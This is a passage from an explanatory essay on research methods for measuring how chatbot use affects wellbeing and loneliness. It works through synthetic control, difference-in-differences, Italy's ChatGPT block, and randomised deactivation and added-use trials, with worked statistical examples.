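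The method doesn't need a baseline for each person. A national survey that has asked about life satisfaction every year since 2010 describes the country before chatbots, even though different people answer it each time. Hospital records, antidepressant prescriptions and helpline call counts may also go back that far. But researchers can use these data to estimate how a chatbot's arrival affected a whole population, including people who never used it, not directly how it affected its users.

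### Building the stand-in

Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out the method, which has four main steps.

1. **Choose the donors.** These are unexposed places that otherwise resemble the exposed one.
2. **Find the weights.** A computer searches for the weights that make the sum of (exposed place's score − weighted average of donors' scores)² as small as possible over the years before the change. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. Researchers often match other traits as well, such as income.
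3. **Project forward.** The same weights, applied to the donors' later scores, give the counterfactual.
4. **Read the gap.** The estimated effect is the exposed place's actual score minus the projected one.

Suppose a chatbot launches in one country at the start of year 5 but not in three others, which we call donors A, B and C. The best weights are 0.6 for donor A, 0.4 for donor B and zero for donor C.

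| Average life satisfaction (0 to 10) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 (after launch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Donor B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Donor C | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Synthetic country | 6.60 | 6.72 | 6.78 | 6.82 | 6.92 |
| Exposed country | 6.60 | 6.72 | 6.78 | 6.82 | 6.82 |

The estimated effect is 6.82 − 6.92 = −0.10. A before-and-after comparison would have shown no change, because the exposed country scored 6.82 in both year 4 and year 5. Difference-in-differences over the same two years, with all three donors weighted equally, would have given −0.30, because donor C happened to have a very good year.

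Most donors usually get a weight of zero, which makes the stand-in easy to inspect. Abadie describes a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected income per head in West Germany. The synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, and the other 11 donors got zero weight. A reader who knows these countries can object to the mix. For instance, if reunification also slowed Austria's economy, the synthetic West Germany grew too slowly and the study underestimated how much income West Germany lost.

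Researchers can also calculate and publish the weights before they see any later scores. This stops them from trying different donors until they get a result they like.

### Pretending that each donor was exposed

A gap of 0.10 might not be unusual, since even a good stand-in eventually diverges from the real country. With only one exposed country, researchers can't judge this from the usual margin of error. Instead, they treat each donor in turn as if it were the exposed country, build a synthetic version of it from the others, and measure the gap that appears without a launch.

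Some donors are hard to match even before the launch, so a large gap afterwards means little for them. Researchers therefore compare

ratio = typical gap after the launch / typical gap before it

Suppose the exposed country differed from its stand-in by 0.02 points in a typical year before exposure and by 0.10 afterwards, a ratio of 5. If 1 of the 19 donor countries also has a ratio of at least 5, then 2 of the 20 countries do, and the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With only three donors, the p-value could not be lower than 1/4, however harmful the chatbot was.

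Placebo dates can also test the comparison. When the researchers pretended that Germany had reunified in 1980, the synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one for the next ten years, and the gap opened only around 1990. This is good evidence that the synthetic version could predict West Germany's economy before reunification.

### Matching the trend but not the level

If the exposed country in the example had scored one point higher every year, no blend of the donors could have matched it, because even donor A would have scored too low. Abadie advises against ordinary synthetic control when the match is poor.

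One answer is *synthetic difference-in-differences*, which Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, developed by combining the two methods. The stand-in only has to run parallel to the exposed place, at any distance from it:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (weighted donors after − weighted donors before)

The "before" score is also a weighted average. It gives more weight to the earlier years that best predict the donors' later scores, so an unusual year long ago counts for little.

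The choice of method can matter a lot. Arkhangelsky and colleagues reanalysed a tobacco tax that California introduced in 1989, using 38 other states for comparison. They estimated that the tax cut yearly cigarette sales by 27.4 packs per person using difference-in-differences, 19.8 using synthetic control and 13.4 using the method that combines the two. They consider the last figure the most credible, but its standard error is 7.6, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 28 packs to a rise of about 1.

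### What the places and records have to be like

The earlier record needs to be long. With 30 donors and four years of data, some blend will nearly always fit by luck, and there is no particular reason to expect it to keep fitting. Twenty years of close agreement is much less likely to happen by chance, though a record that long may include a change in the survey's wording or in how doctors record depression.

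The donors must also stay unexposed and avoid large shocks of their own. Finding unexposed donors is a serious problem with ChatGPT because it launched almost everywhere at once. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) used synthetic difference-in-differences to compare 120 countries that had access at launch with 27 that didn't. It measured how often programmers uploaded code to GitHub, a site for sharing software, but researchers could in principle measure life satisfaction instead.

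The countries without access would be poor donors for that purpose. They included China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, where war, censorship and politics influence both how people feel and what they tell a survey. The GitHub study also had only two quarters of data after the launch, and ChatGPT was available for just one month of the first. Waiting longer would have allowed more time for effects to develop, but also for people in the donor countries to find other chatbots.

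Finally, access has to differ sharply between places. Studies of earlier technologies could sometimes use differences in access created by existing infrastructure. Columbia Business School describes research on broadband and young people's mental health in which a town's distance from an old telephone exchange influenced when it got fast internet. Engineers had built the exchanges long before the internet, so their locations were unrelated to later trends in mental health. A chatbot needs no new cables, so it becomes available on the same day in towns near an exchange and towns far from one.

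### How an effect shrinks in the average

Even perfect donors don't solve the problem, mentioned earlier, that population records average over everyone:

change in the population average = share who use the chatbot × average effect on users

If 15% of a population uses a chatbot and it lowers their wellbeing by 0.10 SD, the population's average falls by only 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 SD, which is called *dilution*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small by comparing two countries before and after, researchers would need about 140,000 people in each of the four surveys.

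Larger surveys wouldn't be enough to detect a small effect. If average wellbeing in each country changes by 0.03 SD in a typical year because of its own economy, weather and politics, an effect half that size will be hidden by these changes however many people answer. Abadie warns that small effects can't be told apart from other shocks to a single place.

Researchers can reduce dilution by studying a group in which more people use the chatbot. If 60% of students use it, the same effect on users lowers the student average by 0.06 SD. Researchers could also choose an outcome that responds mainly to the harm they suspect, such as helpline calls about chatbots. However, there is no record of such calls from before chatbots existed, and having an earlier record was the reason to use helpline data.

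Dividing the population effect by the share of users gives the effect on users only if the chatbot doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose the 15% of people who use a chatbot become 0.10 SD worse off, and non-users become 0.01 SD worse off because their friends now spend evenings with it. The population average then falls by 0.015 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0235 SD. Dividing by 0.15 gives an effect on users of 0.16 SD instead of 0.10.

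This kind of spillover doesn't bias the estimate for the population as a whole. It may even be a reason to compare places, because a trial that takes a chatbot away from scattered individuals doesn't change their friends' habits. Spillovers into the donors are more damaging, because if people in a neighbouring country get the chatbot from friends across the border, wellbeing changes there too and the gap between the two places narrows.

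### Facebook, one college at a time

The closest precedent is a study of Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until anyone could join in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this gradual rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

Researchers worked out when 775 colleges had gained access to Facebook, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed new colleges as they joined. The American College Health Association matched these dates to more than 430,000 answers from a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the researchers knew only whether a student's college had access when the student answered.

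"Social Media and Mental Health" used difference-in-differences to compare colleges that gained access to Facebook with colleges whose access did not change. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD, which it estimated is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression on the PHQ-9 from 25% to 27%.

The effect was detectable largely because about 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook profile by September 2005, so including non-users diluted the average only slightly. If Facebook affected only students who joined, the effect on them was roughly 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10 SD. If only 15% had joined, the same effect on each user would have moved the average by 0.015 SD, which even this very large study would probably have missed.

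More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. Trends in mental health might also have differed between colleges, so Braghieri and colleagues checked for this in the surveys from before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed for different lengths of time. This comparison doesn't assume that the trends were parallel across colleges.

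Another problem with a staggered rollout is that the effect can change over time. Facebook's effect seemed to grow, so a college that already had it was still changing and made a poor comparison for one that had just gained access. The researchers repeated the analysis with newer methods designed for this problem and got similar results.

This is fairly strong evidence that Facebook harmed students' mental health in those years, even though the researchers had no baseline for any individual student. Braghieri and colleagues think unfavourable comparisons with other students explain much of the effect. Chatbots don't show people their classmates' social lives, so we can infer little about chatbots from this result.

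### Phone bans in American schools

Since 2023, many American states have banned or restricted smartphones in schools. In *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, Saffer (2026) applied synthetic difference-in-differences to these bans, using a national survey of parents about their children.

The first version of the paper used data on 11- to 17-year-olds from 2016 to 2024. Only Florida, Indiana and Louisiana had bans early enough to count, and Indiana and Louisiana had just one year of data after their bans. Saffer found no clear effect on screen time or on any of eight measures of psychological wellbeing, such as whether a child showed interest and curiosity. Two of the eight measures also failed a check for parallel trends before the bans.

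To find out what the study could have detected, Saffer removed the three states, picked three others at random, added a pretend effect to their scores and reran the analysis 1,000 times. Saffer then varied the size of the effect until the analysis detected it 80% of the time. For interest and curiosity, this required an effect of 3.3 percentage points, which is about 0.1 SD, or more than six times the diluted effect in the chatbot example.

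The estimate was a fall of 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.6 to a rise of 1.0. A large average improvement on that measure is unlikely, but a small benefit or a moderate harm is still possible. The headline of Saffer's own summary for general readers, *School Smartphone Bans Show No Effect on Youth Mental Health* (ProMarket, 2026), is therefore too strong.

A ban during lessons may also change children's total screen time too little to affect their wellbeing. Estimated weekday screen time rose by about a minute and a half, though the study would probably have missed any change smaller than seven minutes.

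Saffer later revised the paper to include data from 2025, when 21 states enforced bans, and to focus on 14- to 17-year-olds. Saffer still found no evidence that the bans improved mental health. Including more states with bans should make the estimates more precise, but most of those states had enforced them for only a few months.

Other researchers have studied schools instead of states, which reduces dilution because they know which schools removed phones. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Alcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied schools that started locking students' phones in pouches, each at a different time. Phone use fell substantially, but so did students' wellbeing in the first year. According to ProMarket, wellbeing at school improved in later years. A study that stopped after one year, as Saffer's first version had to for two of its three states, would have missed the later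 improvement.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Access to a chatbot itself changed more sharply in Italy. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned late that month. Neighbouring countries kept access throughout, so there were plenty of countries to compare it with.

Economists soon studied the block, but they looked at work and money rather than wellbeing. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the block, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce any output. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't clearly change, though they did slightly less routine work. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market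 Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the block than shares in less exposed ones.

The programming result changed between versions of the research. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the block. That figure came from a smaller sample and was based on releases of finished software, which are rare. The later paper used a larger sample and broader measures, and the drop disappeared. Even a sudden block with good comparison countries can produce a misleading result when researchers have only a few days of data.

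None of the studies found here measured loneliness, mood or life satisfaction. A yearly survey would be little use for studying a four-week block, so researchers would need weekly or daily data, such as helpline calls. They would also have to allow for Easter, which fell on the second weekend of the block.

Many Italians probably kept using chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control to compare Italy with other EU countries, and found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be abroad, rose after the block. So did the use of Tor, another tool for getting round restrictions. Rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard remained available too, according to their later paper. These workarounds dilute the effect a second time:

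change in the average = share who used it × share of them who lost access × effect of losing it

If 5% of Italians had been using ChatGPT, half of them stopped, and stopping changed their wellbeing by 0.10 SD, the national average would have moved by 0.0025 SD, which is too small for any survey to detect. As with GPT-4o's retirement, the estimate would also leave out committed users who found a way to keep their access.

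### When the service goes down

An outage is another accident that removes access regardless of how users are feeling. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found frustration, jokes, anxiety and accounts of how people coped. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common these reactions were.

Because the outage was worldwide, no country could serve as a comparison. Researchers who were already sending users brief questions several times a day could still compare those users' moods just before, during and after an outage. A regional outage would be better, since users elsewhere could serve as the comparison. But an outage of a few hours can only show how people react to losing a chatbot they probably expect to have back the same day.

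## What happens when people are randomly made to stop?

An outage takes a chatbot away from everyone at once and usually ends within hours. Researchers can remove it for longer, and from only some people, by paying existing users to stop and letting chance decide who does. This is a *deactivation experiment*, and the basic calculation is a subtraction:

effect of stopping = average score of people assigned to stop − average score of people assigned to carry on

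Suppose a group of long-standing users would average 4.0 on the 3-to-9 loneliness scale if they had never used a chatbot, but years of use have raised their average to 4.6. Researchers randomly tell half of them to stop. Two weeks later those people average 4.5 and the others still average 4.6, so stopping has lowered loneliness by 0.1 points. Past use had raised both groups' scores by about the same amount, so its effect cancels out when the researchers compare them. They can therefore measure the effect of stopping without knowing what the average would have been without chatbots, but they can't learn that average from the experiment.

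### Paying people to leave Facebook

The design comes from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent more time offline, both with family and friends and watching television alone. Their subjective wellbeing improved, and they kept using Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

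Two of the same economists then led a far larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

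Asking the control group to stop for a week means that everyone has agreed to the same kind of study and has some experience of stopping. People in the control group are then less likely to drop out in disappointment or to guess what the researchers hope to find. The drawback is that the groups then differ by only five weeks.

At the end, people said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a person from the median to just above the 52nd percentile.

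Seven earlier experiments on giving up social media found an average improvement of 0.11 SD when weighted by their precision. The largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a study of only 140 people. Small experiments often give inflated estimates, so the first results on chatbots may well be too large too.

People who stop using one app may also spend more time on others. Phone records from some participants showed that leaving Facebook cut their time on it by 37 minutes a day but their total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes. Instagram users moved all of the time they saved to other apps. The estimates therefore compare using Facebook or Instagram with what people did instead, which was mostly using other phone apps.

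Allcott and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without randomisation. They used the same data to compare heavier and lighter users, adjusting for other differences, and to follow individuals over time. Both methods gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign, and the direction of the bias was unpredictable. This is a good reason to be wary of the surveys of chatbot users described earlier, since nobody can correct a bias without knowing its direction.

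### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues applied this design to chatbots between May and July 2026. The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, so people couldn't switch from ChatGPT to a rival in that browser. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from a phone or another computer.

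Participants answered five surveys, the first just before the break and the last at the end of it, and 11 short daily surveys. The estimates below compare how much the two groups changed.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05 |
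| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |

Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing showed no significant change, but this isn't strong evidence that stopping has no effect on mood. At the follow-up two weeks later, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.08 SD, with a 95% interval (calculated from the p-value) of about −0.07 to 0.22. An effect as large as that of stopping Facebook use is well within that interval.

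According to the paper's abstract, people who stopped spent significantly more time socialising, but the average difference over the two weeks was not significant. The gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day, as we would expect if people needed time to make plans or get used to asking each other for help.

Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of using a chatbot. But only 8% of the comments from the two-week group mentioned turning to others for something they would have asked AI. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% said their interactions had become worse or were mixed.

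Zhao and colleagues also tested whether social contact explained the fall in loneliness. People's satisfaction with their social lives after one week statistically accounted for a drop of 0.05 SD by the end, and time spent socialising accounted for 0.03 SD in a separate model. The study randomized who gave up AI, but not how much people socialised or how satisfied they were with their social lives, so this part of the analysis is open to confounding. For example, someone who was already becoming less lonely might have gone out more.

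Loneliness fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.02), but the fall did not vary detectably with daily time spent on AI (p = 0.97). One explanation is that a chatbot gradually becomes part of people's routines and replaces more of their human contact. However, the researchers didn't randomise when people opened their accounts, so those who signed up in 2023 may already have differed from later users, for example by having jobs with plenty of colleagues to ask. The lack of a link with daily use also counts slightly against the idea that chatbots gradually replace human contact, although people often estimate their own use poorly.

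### Who agreed, and who dropped out

Nearly everyone who is deeply attached to a chatbot may have refused to take part. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues screened, 2,895 were willing to stop for the money, and the study enrolled 625 of them. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among these people, but the experiment can't show how stopping would affect those who declined. Suppose a third of users would accept the payment, and stopping would make them 0.10 SD less lonely but make everyone else 0.05 SD lonelier. The average effect on all users would be zero, but the experiment would still correctly estimate an effect of −0.10 SD for people willing to take part.

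The Facebook study had the same problem on a larger scale. Meta invited 10.6 million people, and about 1 in 600 of them were in the final analysis. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to match Facebook's users on characteristics such as education and political party, but they warn that the sample may still differ in ways they didn't observe.

Dropping out is a more serious threat because it can make the groups less comparable. In the chatbot study, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. This is *differential attrition*, which the one-day break was supposed to limit. The difference may be due to money, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn $5.71 and then had less reason to stay in the study.

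If the control group mostly lost people whose social lives had picked up and who had no time for surveys, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the original group. The two-week break would then look beneficial even if it did nothing.

Zhao and colleagues handled dropout in two ways. Their main model uses every answer people gave before leaving and assumes that dropouts would have scored like similar people who stayed. As a check, they gave extra weight to participants who finished but resembled those who didn't, and the results were similar. Both methods rely on information the researchers had, so neither can correct for something that happened to a person after their last survey.

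Another approach is to work out how bad the problem could be. *Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee, assume that being assigned to the longer break made some people finish who would otherwise have left, and made nobody leave. The two-week group then contains surplus finishers who have no counterparts among the controls. As a share of its finishers they are

(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 = 13.5%

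or about 36 of 263 people. Nobody knows which 36, so the researcher tries the two extremes, removing first the loneliest 36 and then the least lonely 36. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, this shifts the group's average by about 0.25 SD in either direction. An effect of −0.10 could then be anything from −0.35 to +0.15. Adjusting for starting scores narrows the range to roughly −0.27 to +0.07, if those scores correlate with the final ones at 0.73 as before.

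These are worst cases, and the surplus people were unlikely to all be at one end of the scale. But the range includes zero, so the finding depends on assumptions about who left. In the Facebook study, the gap in completion was only about two percentage points. Allcott and colleagues calculated Lee bounds and found some improvement in emotional state even in the worst case.

### How secure is a tenth of an SD?

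Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that Zhao and colleagues planned a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Surveying people repeatedly helped them detect a smaller effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD and a 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.01.

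With that standard error, only estimates beyond about 0.09 SD are statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study like this would detect it about one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 0.09 SD. The true effect could therefore easily be half the published one. The follow-up estimate is larger, at −0.16, but too uncertain to show that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

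The researchers had also registered a different main analysis, which would compare loneliness at the end of the break, adjusted for loneliness at the start. Instead they used all five surveys and added demographic characteristics to the model. They disclosed both changes, and found consistent results when they left the characteristics out. A version of the planned comparison, weighted for dropout, gave estimates "similar in magnitude and direction". But similar estimates can differ in precision. If scores at the start and end correlated at 0.73, a comparison of 500 people would have a standard error of about 0.06, and an effect of 0.10 would not be significant. The correlation was probably higher over only two weeks, which would make the standard error smaller.

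Zhao and colleagues made separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, but didn't adjust either p-value for testing both. The simplest adjustment, doubling, would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056. But social support and in-person contact also changed in the expected direction and stayed significant after adjustment, so loneliness isn't the only evidence of an effect.

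Everyone also knew what they had given up, so people who went two weeks without AI may have felt they ought to have become more sociable and answered accordingly. The one-day break makes the study's purpose harder to guess but doesn't hide it. The lack of change in mood is mildly reassuring, because people who wanted to please the researchers might also have claimed to be happier.

The follow-up gives more cause for concern. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI considerably less than the controls were, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. This doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because the records exclude other chatbots and people who chose not to share. But the mismatch shows why a study like this should include some outcomes that don't depend on what participants say.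 For social contact, these could be phone records or reports from a friend.

OpenAI funded the payments to participants. The researchers say the company had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and the result is not favorable to its product.

### Being told to stop and actually stopping

Some participants used AI when they weren't supposed to. Zhao and colleagues kept them in their randomly assigned groups for the main estimate, which is therefore an intention-to-treat effect. It measures the effect of being told and paid to stop for 14 days instead of one.

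Leaving out the 49 people in the two-week group who finished the study but broke the rules would undo the randomisation. If people tended to lapse during a lonely or stressful week, those who remained would have had an easier fortnight and would look less lonely than the controls, whatever effect AI had.

Researchers can instead estimate the effect of stopping on compliers, the people who stop only if assigned to. They divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference between groups in the share who stopped, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

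Among people who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group complied fully. If none of the controls stopped for the full two weeks, the effect on compliers is roughly −0.10 / 0.81 = −0.12 SD. If we count everyone who dropped out as not having stopped, the share falls to 70% and the effect becomes −0.14 SD.

Both figures treat a person who sent one message on day 12 as if they had never stopped. If most lapses were that brief, the effect of a complete break is closer to −0.10. Some people could also be wrongly counted as having stopped, because the extension couldn't detect Gemini use on a phone and the researchers had to rely on people to admit it.

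Allcott and colleagues avoided some of this by measuring compliance by degree:

compliance = 1 − (share of days the person used the platform / average share in the control group)

Compliance is scored relative to the controls, who used Facebook on about 90% of days, so someone who never logged in scores 1 and someone who used it on 45% of days scores 0.5. Assignment to the six-week break raised average compliance by 0.87. The published 0.060 SD is the effect on compliers, so the intention-to-treat effect was about 0.052 SD (0.060 × 0.87). Zhao and colleagues' 0.10 isn't directly comparable with the published figure because it is an intention-to-treat effect and concerns loneliness instead of mood.

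### Why stopping isn't starting in reverse

A two-week break can show what years of use did only if those effects wear off within the two weeks. In the example at the beginning of this section, use had raised loneliness by 0.6 points but stopping lowered it by only 0.1, so a developer who took the 0.1 as the whole harm would underestimate it by a factor of six.

People might recover slowly for several reasons. A colleague who used to get questions every day may have moved on to other work, and someone who has let a chatbot write every awkward message for two years may have become worse at writing them. Friends who now ask chatbots for advice won't start calling again just because one person has stopped using one.

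A break can also have effects unrelated to earlier use. Suppose the chatbot had never affected loneliness, so that users average 4.0 with or without it. Two weeks off is a novelty, and people who have agreed to it may fill the time with dinners and visits. If their average falls to 3.9 as a result, the experiment shows the same 0.1-point reduction as before, even though the chatbot had done no harm.

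The break itself may also make people lonelier. Someone who suddenly has to work without a chatbot may stay late and miss dinner with other people. The experiment would then seem to show that using the chatbot had kept them from being lonely. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of longer working hours, which counts against this particular problem.

Their follow-up offers some evidence against a pure novelty effect, since the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. But people who had revived a friendship during the break might have kept it up even if AI had played no part in its decline. Lasting effects also mean that people may not go back to normal when a break ends. In the 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that a month away from Facebook changed how much people used it afterwards, so returning users differed from people who had never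 taken a break.

Facebook is the only product for which researchers have estimated the effects of both gaining access and leaving. The study of its arrival at American colleges found that mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, and leaving it in 2020 improved emotional state by 0.060 SD. The effects are similar in size, but this may be a coincidence. In the college study, a whole campus gained access at once, before Facebook had a news feed. In 2020, individuals of all ages left a very different product while their friends stayed.

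Zhao and colleagues' trial of stopping chatbot use and the French trial of adding it at least had results in the same direction, since the French participants became lonelier. But the French participants added conversations about their own lives, while Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly gave up help with practical tasks, so one result can't confirm the other.

### Longer breaks and partial ones

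A longer break would help separate these explanations. If the benefit comes from novelty, it should fade by the second or third month, but it should grow if people are slowly rebuilding contacts that AI had displaced. Researchers could randomly assign people to stop for two weeks, six weeks or six months, and survey everyone on the same dates.

The obstacle to a six-month break is finding people who would agree to it. At $40 a week, it would cost $1,040 per person, or more than $300,000 for a group the size of Zhao and colleagues'. Many people whose jobs depend on AI couldn't accept at any realistic price, so volunteers would become less typical as the break got longer. Dropout would probably rise too. Researchers could reduce the difference in dropout between groups by paying both equally for surveys and continuing to survey people who had gone back to AI.

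Partial breaks would be easier to accept than complete ones and closer to what people might do in practice. Zhao and colleagues consider complete abstention neither practical nor desirable for most people, given how useful AI can be. A trial could randomly assign people to keep all of their usual time with AI, half of it or none. If cutting use by half brought most of the benefit, a daily limit might be enough. If only a complete break helped, the benefit might come from the break itself or from having to take every question to a person instead of a chatbot.

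Researchers could also block AI in the evenings but leave it available during working hours, or block only personal conversations and allow practical ones. Blocking only personal conversations would be especially useful because most research has focused on the risks of companionship, yet Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness after removing mainly practical help. It would require a classifier to decide which conversations to block, and the classifier would make some mistakes.

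Finally, researchers could randomise whole offices or groups of friends to stop together. Someone who gives up AI alone may turn to colleagues who would rather they asked a chatbot, but if the whole office gives it up, colleagues also come to them with questions. Randomising groups instead of individuals takes many more participants for the same precision, but such a trial could reveal effects on people's social lives that neither Zhao and colleagues nor the Facebook studies could measure.

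## What happens when use or the model itself is randomly varied?

Researchers can run an experiment without taking chatbots away, as Zhao and colleagues did. They can ask a random half of the participants to use a chatbot more than they do now, or give everyone a chatbot and let chance decide which version each person gets. The two estimands are

effect of adding use = average score if asked to use it more − average score if left alone

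effect of a version = average score with version A − average score with version B

Neither method measures the effect of the use people had already chosen. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot ten times a month score 4.0 on the 3-to-9 loneliness scale, and asking them to talk to it every day raises their score to 4.1. If they would have scored 4.3 without a chatbot, their own use was helping and only the extra use does harm. If they would have scored 3.7, their own use had already done three times as much harm as the extra use. The trial would show an increase of 0.1 in both cases. A comparison of chatbot versions can't distinguish these cases either.

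### Daily conversations on request

In the largest trial of added chatbot use, a French study, Fréget and colleagues asked half of 12,365 adults to talk to a chatbot about their own lives every day for 28 days. That half ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the other half. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The trial was so large that the researchers could probably detect a change of 0.05 SD, or about 0.07 points on the loneliness scale. An effect could therefore be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

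These are intention-to-treat effects. To estimate the effect of the conversations themselves, researchers need to know how many took place, and this trial relied on participants to report that. In the trial's *Questionnaire*, researchers asked participants to keep a private daily tally and report the total at the end. Participants earned a bonus for reporting a total, regardless of its size, which removed one reason to exaggerate. Some may still have been embarrassed to admit how often they forgot.

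Suppose the request raised loneliness by 0.06 SD, and the treatment group reported 20 days of conversation against 4 in the control group. If each day has the same effect, that effect is 0.06 / 16 = 0.00375 SD per day. If the treatment group actually conversed on only 12 days, it is 0.06 / 8 = 0.0075 SD, or twice as much. Exaggerated compliance therefore understates the harm per day of conversation, but it does not change the intention-to-treat effect of 0.06 SD.

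The order of the questions is a smaller worry. The wellbeing questions came before the AI questions in the first survey, but after them in the second. People who have just recalled how often they told a chatbot their troubles over 25 days may then answer differently when asked whether they lack company. The control group saw the same questions, but most of them presumably had fewer such conversations to recall, so comparing the groups may not remove this effect. Question order should have less influence on the number of dinners people reported eating alone, which also rose.

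Participants could use any chatbot they liked, which makes the result more relevant to everyday life in France. But people who picked Le Chat may differ from people who picked ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether some chatbots did more harm than others. The researchers never saw the conversations and instead asked participants how far the AI had taken their side in conflicts with people close to them.

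Fréget and colleagues set out opposite predictions in their analysis plan. Talking to a chatbot might help people work through their feelings or encourage them to brood, and it might support their relationships or replace some of them. The results fit the more negative prediction in each pair. But a daily instruction to think about their worries might make people brood even if they wrote them in a notebook, and the trial had no group that used a notebook instead of a chatbot.

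Instructed use also differs from wanted use. Most people presumably open a chatbot to talk about their lives when they have something to say, but the treatment group had to find a personal topic on all 28 days. Suppose a conversation helps on the five days a month when someone wants one and does slight harm on the other 23. Members of the control group were free to talk on their own five days, so the benefit of those conversations largely cancels out of the comparison, leaving the harm from the other 23. The trial could then correctly find that daily conversations on request are bad for people even if the ones they choose to have are good for them.

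(The control group's use may not have been quite usual. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), they also noted each day whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters, which could have put the idea into their heads.)

Participants in this trial who had never used a chatbot deserve more attention, because for them the first survey is a true pre-exposure baseline and the trial estimates the effect of starting. In that survey, participants reported whether they had used generative AI in the past three months, and the instructions offered a short video to anyone unfamiliar with it. The estimate covers only 28 days and only people who started because they were asked to, but very few studies have even this limited evidence. The researchers did not plan to compare participants by earlier AI use, only by loneliness, age, gender, remote work and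 relationship status.

### Nine conditions and one thing nobody randomised

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation topic (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The conditions had no significant effect on wellbeing, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

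This trial found no effect, but it could have missed a small one. Each of its nine conditions had about 109 people, so a comparison of two modes, such as text and neutral voice, had about 327 on each side. Without adjusting for starting scores, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD, which is about four times the smallest difference the French trial could detect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect a harm common to all nine conditions.

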